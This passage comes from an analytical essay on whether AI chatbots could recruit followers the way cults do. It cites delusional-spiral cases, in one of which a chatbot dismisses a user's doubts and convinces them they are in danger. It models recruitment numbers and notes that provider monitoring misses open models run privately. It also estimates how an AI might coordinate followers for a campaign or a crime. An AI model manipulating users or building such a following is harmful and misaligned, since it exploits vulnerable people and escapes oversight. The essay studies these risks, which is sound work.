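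The most serious reported harm has mostly involved one person and one chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations. In one case in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user brought up articles and friends' accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered a suppressed truth. High-demand groups also teach members to discount what outsiders tell them, but this user had no group to join. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people who have been through such episodes have since formed a support group.

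### What would still limit an AI recruiter

An AI would still need receptive people. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one American adult in ten, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Most of them presumably want comfort, not a new way of life. Suppose that of a million people talking to the AI, 100,000 might join, each with a 50% chance per year, and the rest never will. The average chance is 5%, as in the second row of the table. The AI gains 50,000 people in the first year, 25,000 in the second and 12,500 in the third. To keep growing, it must drop the people who will never join and find new ones, so it ends up selecting its targets as human recruiters do. Because its conversations are so cheap, Herley's reasoning about scammers suggests it would give up on people much later than human recruiters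 would.

Finding new people may be difficult. If one person in 100 keeps replying, an AI recruiter would have to message 100 million people to form a million relationships, and messaging platforms can block its accounts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive the message is. A company with a popular chatbot would have a great advantage, because its users start the conversations themselves.

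The need for human company is a harder limit for an AI to remove, since both the missionaries in southern Brazil and the early Unification Church relied on contact between newcomers and members. An AI could handle the early stages and then send people to a workshop run by members. If each guest needed 20 hours of members' time and one in ten joined, recruiting 50,000 people a year would take 10 million hours, or 5,000 members working full time. The group could use new recruits for this work, as Boonville did, but it would then depend again on their skill and loyalty.

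A recruit could also ask a different AI for advice by pasting in the conversation, and might get a blunt warning. But Spiralists often moved their characters to other companies' models and got much the same replies, so a second opinion from an AI is useful only if the person asks a neutral question.

Providers can monitor conversations for signs of trouble. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-related context so that it can recognise risks that build up over several conversations. Changing the model can have a larger effect. Spiralist posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although TechRepublic reports that about half the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active. Neither measure would stop an operator who ran an open model on private computers, and Kirk and colleagues built their relationship-seeking AI from an open model.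 Monitoring by the provider also would not protect users if the provider itself were persuading them.

### The argument over scale

Many people who worry about AI risk think that slightly better persuasion would be enough if an AI could use it on everyone at once. Clark reads the debate experiments as evidence that whoever controls persuasive AI can change society. The recruitment model supports the claim about numbers, since a million recruiters can gain many followers even if each recruiter is very weak. An AI in touch with all these followers could also introduce those who trusted it to each other, such as an engineer and a donor, without either having to meet a leader or attend a service. A group doesn't need many devoted members to do great harm, since only a small share of Aum's members took part in its crimes.

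Sceptics reply that a million weak attachments are not an organisation. Shipley's *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* argues that AI can be a charismatic figure without founding a church or gathering disciples, but Jim Jones relied on both. Peoples Temple could fill most of a hall in San Francisco at short notice because it had buses and because members would notice who stayed at home. A person whose only tie is to a chatbot can ignore its request without losing anyone's respect. An older article in The Conversation, *Gods in the machine*, predicted that different chatbots would produce different doctrines and that their followers would quarrel. So far, Lopez has found Spiralist characters mostly friendly to one another's plans, though each tends to make up its own doctrine.

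Which side is right depends partly on what the AI asks its followers to do. Suppose one in 1,000 of the million people would do whatever it asked. That is 1,000 people, about as many as moved to Jonestown. If the AI asked them to vote, post messages or give money, it would hardly matter if a few told a journalist. If it asked them to help with a crime, and each had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. With 20 people, it would be about 82%. Large numbers therefore help a public campaign much more than a conspiracy. For a conspiracy, the AI would have to find a few reliable people among the million, and sadness at the end of a chat is a poor sign of reliability.
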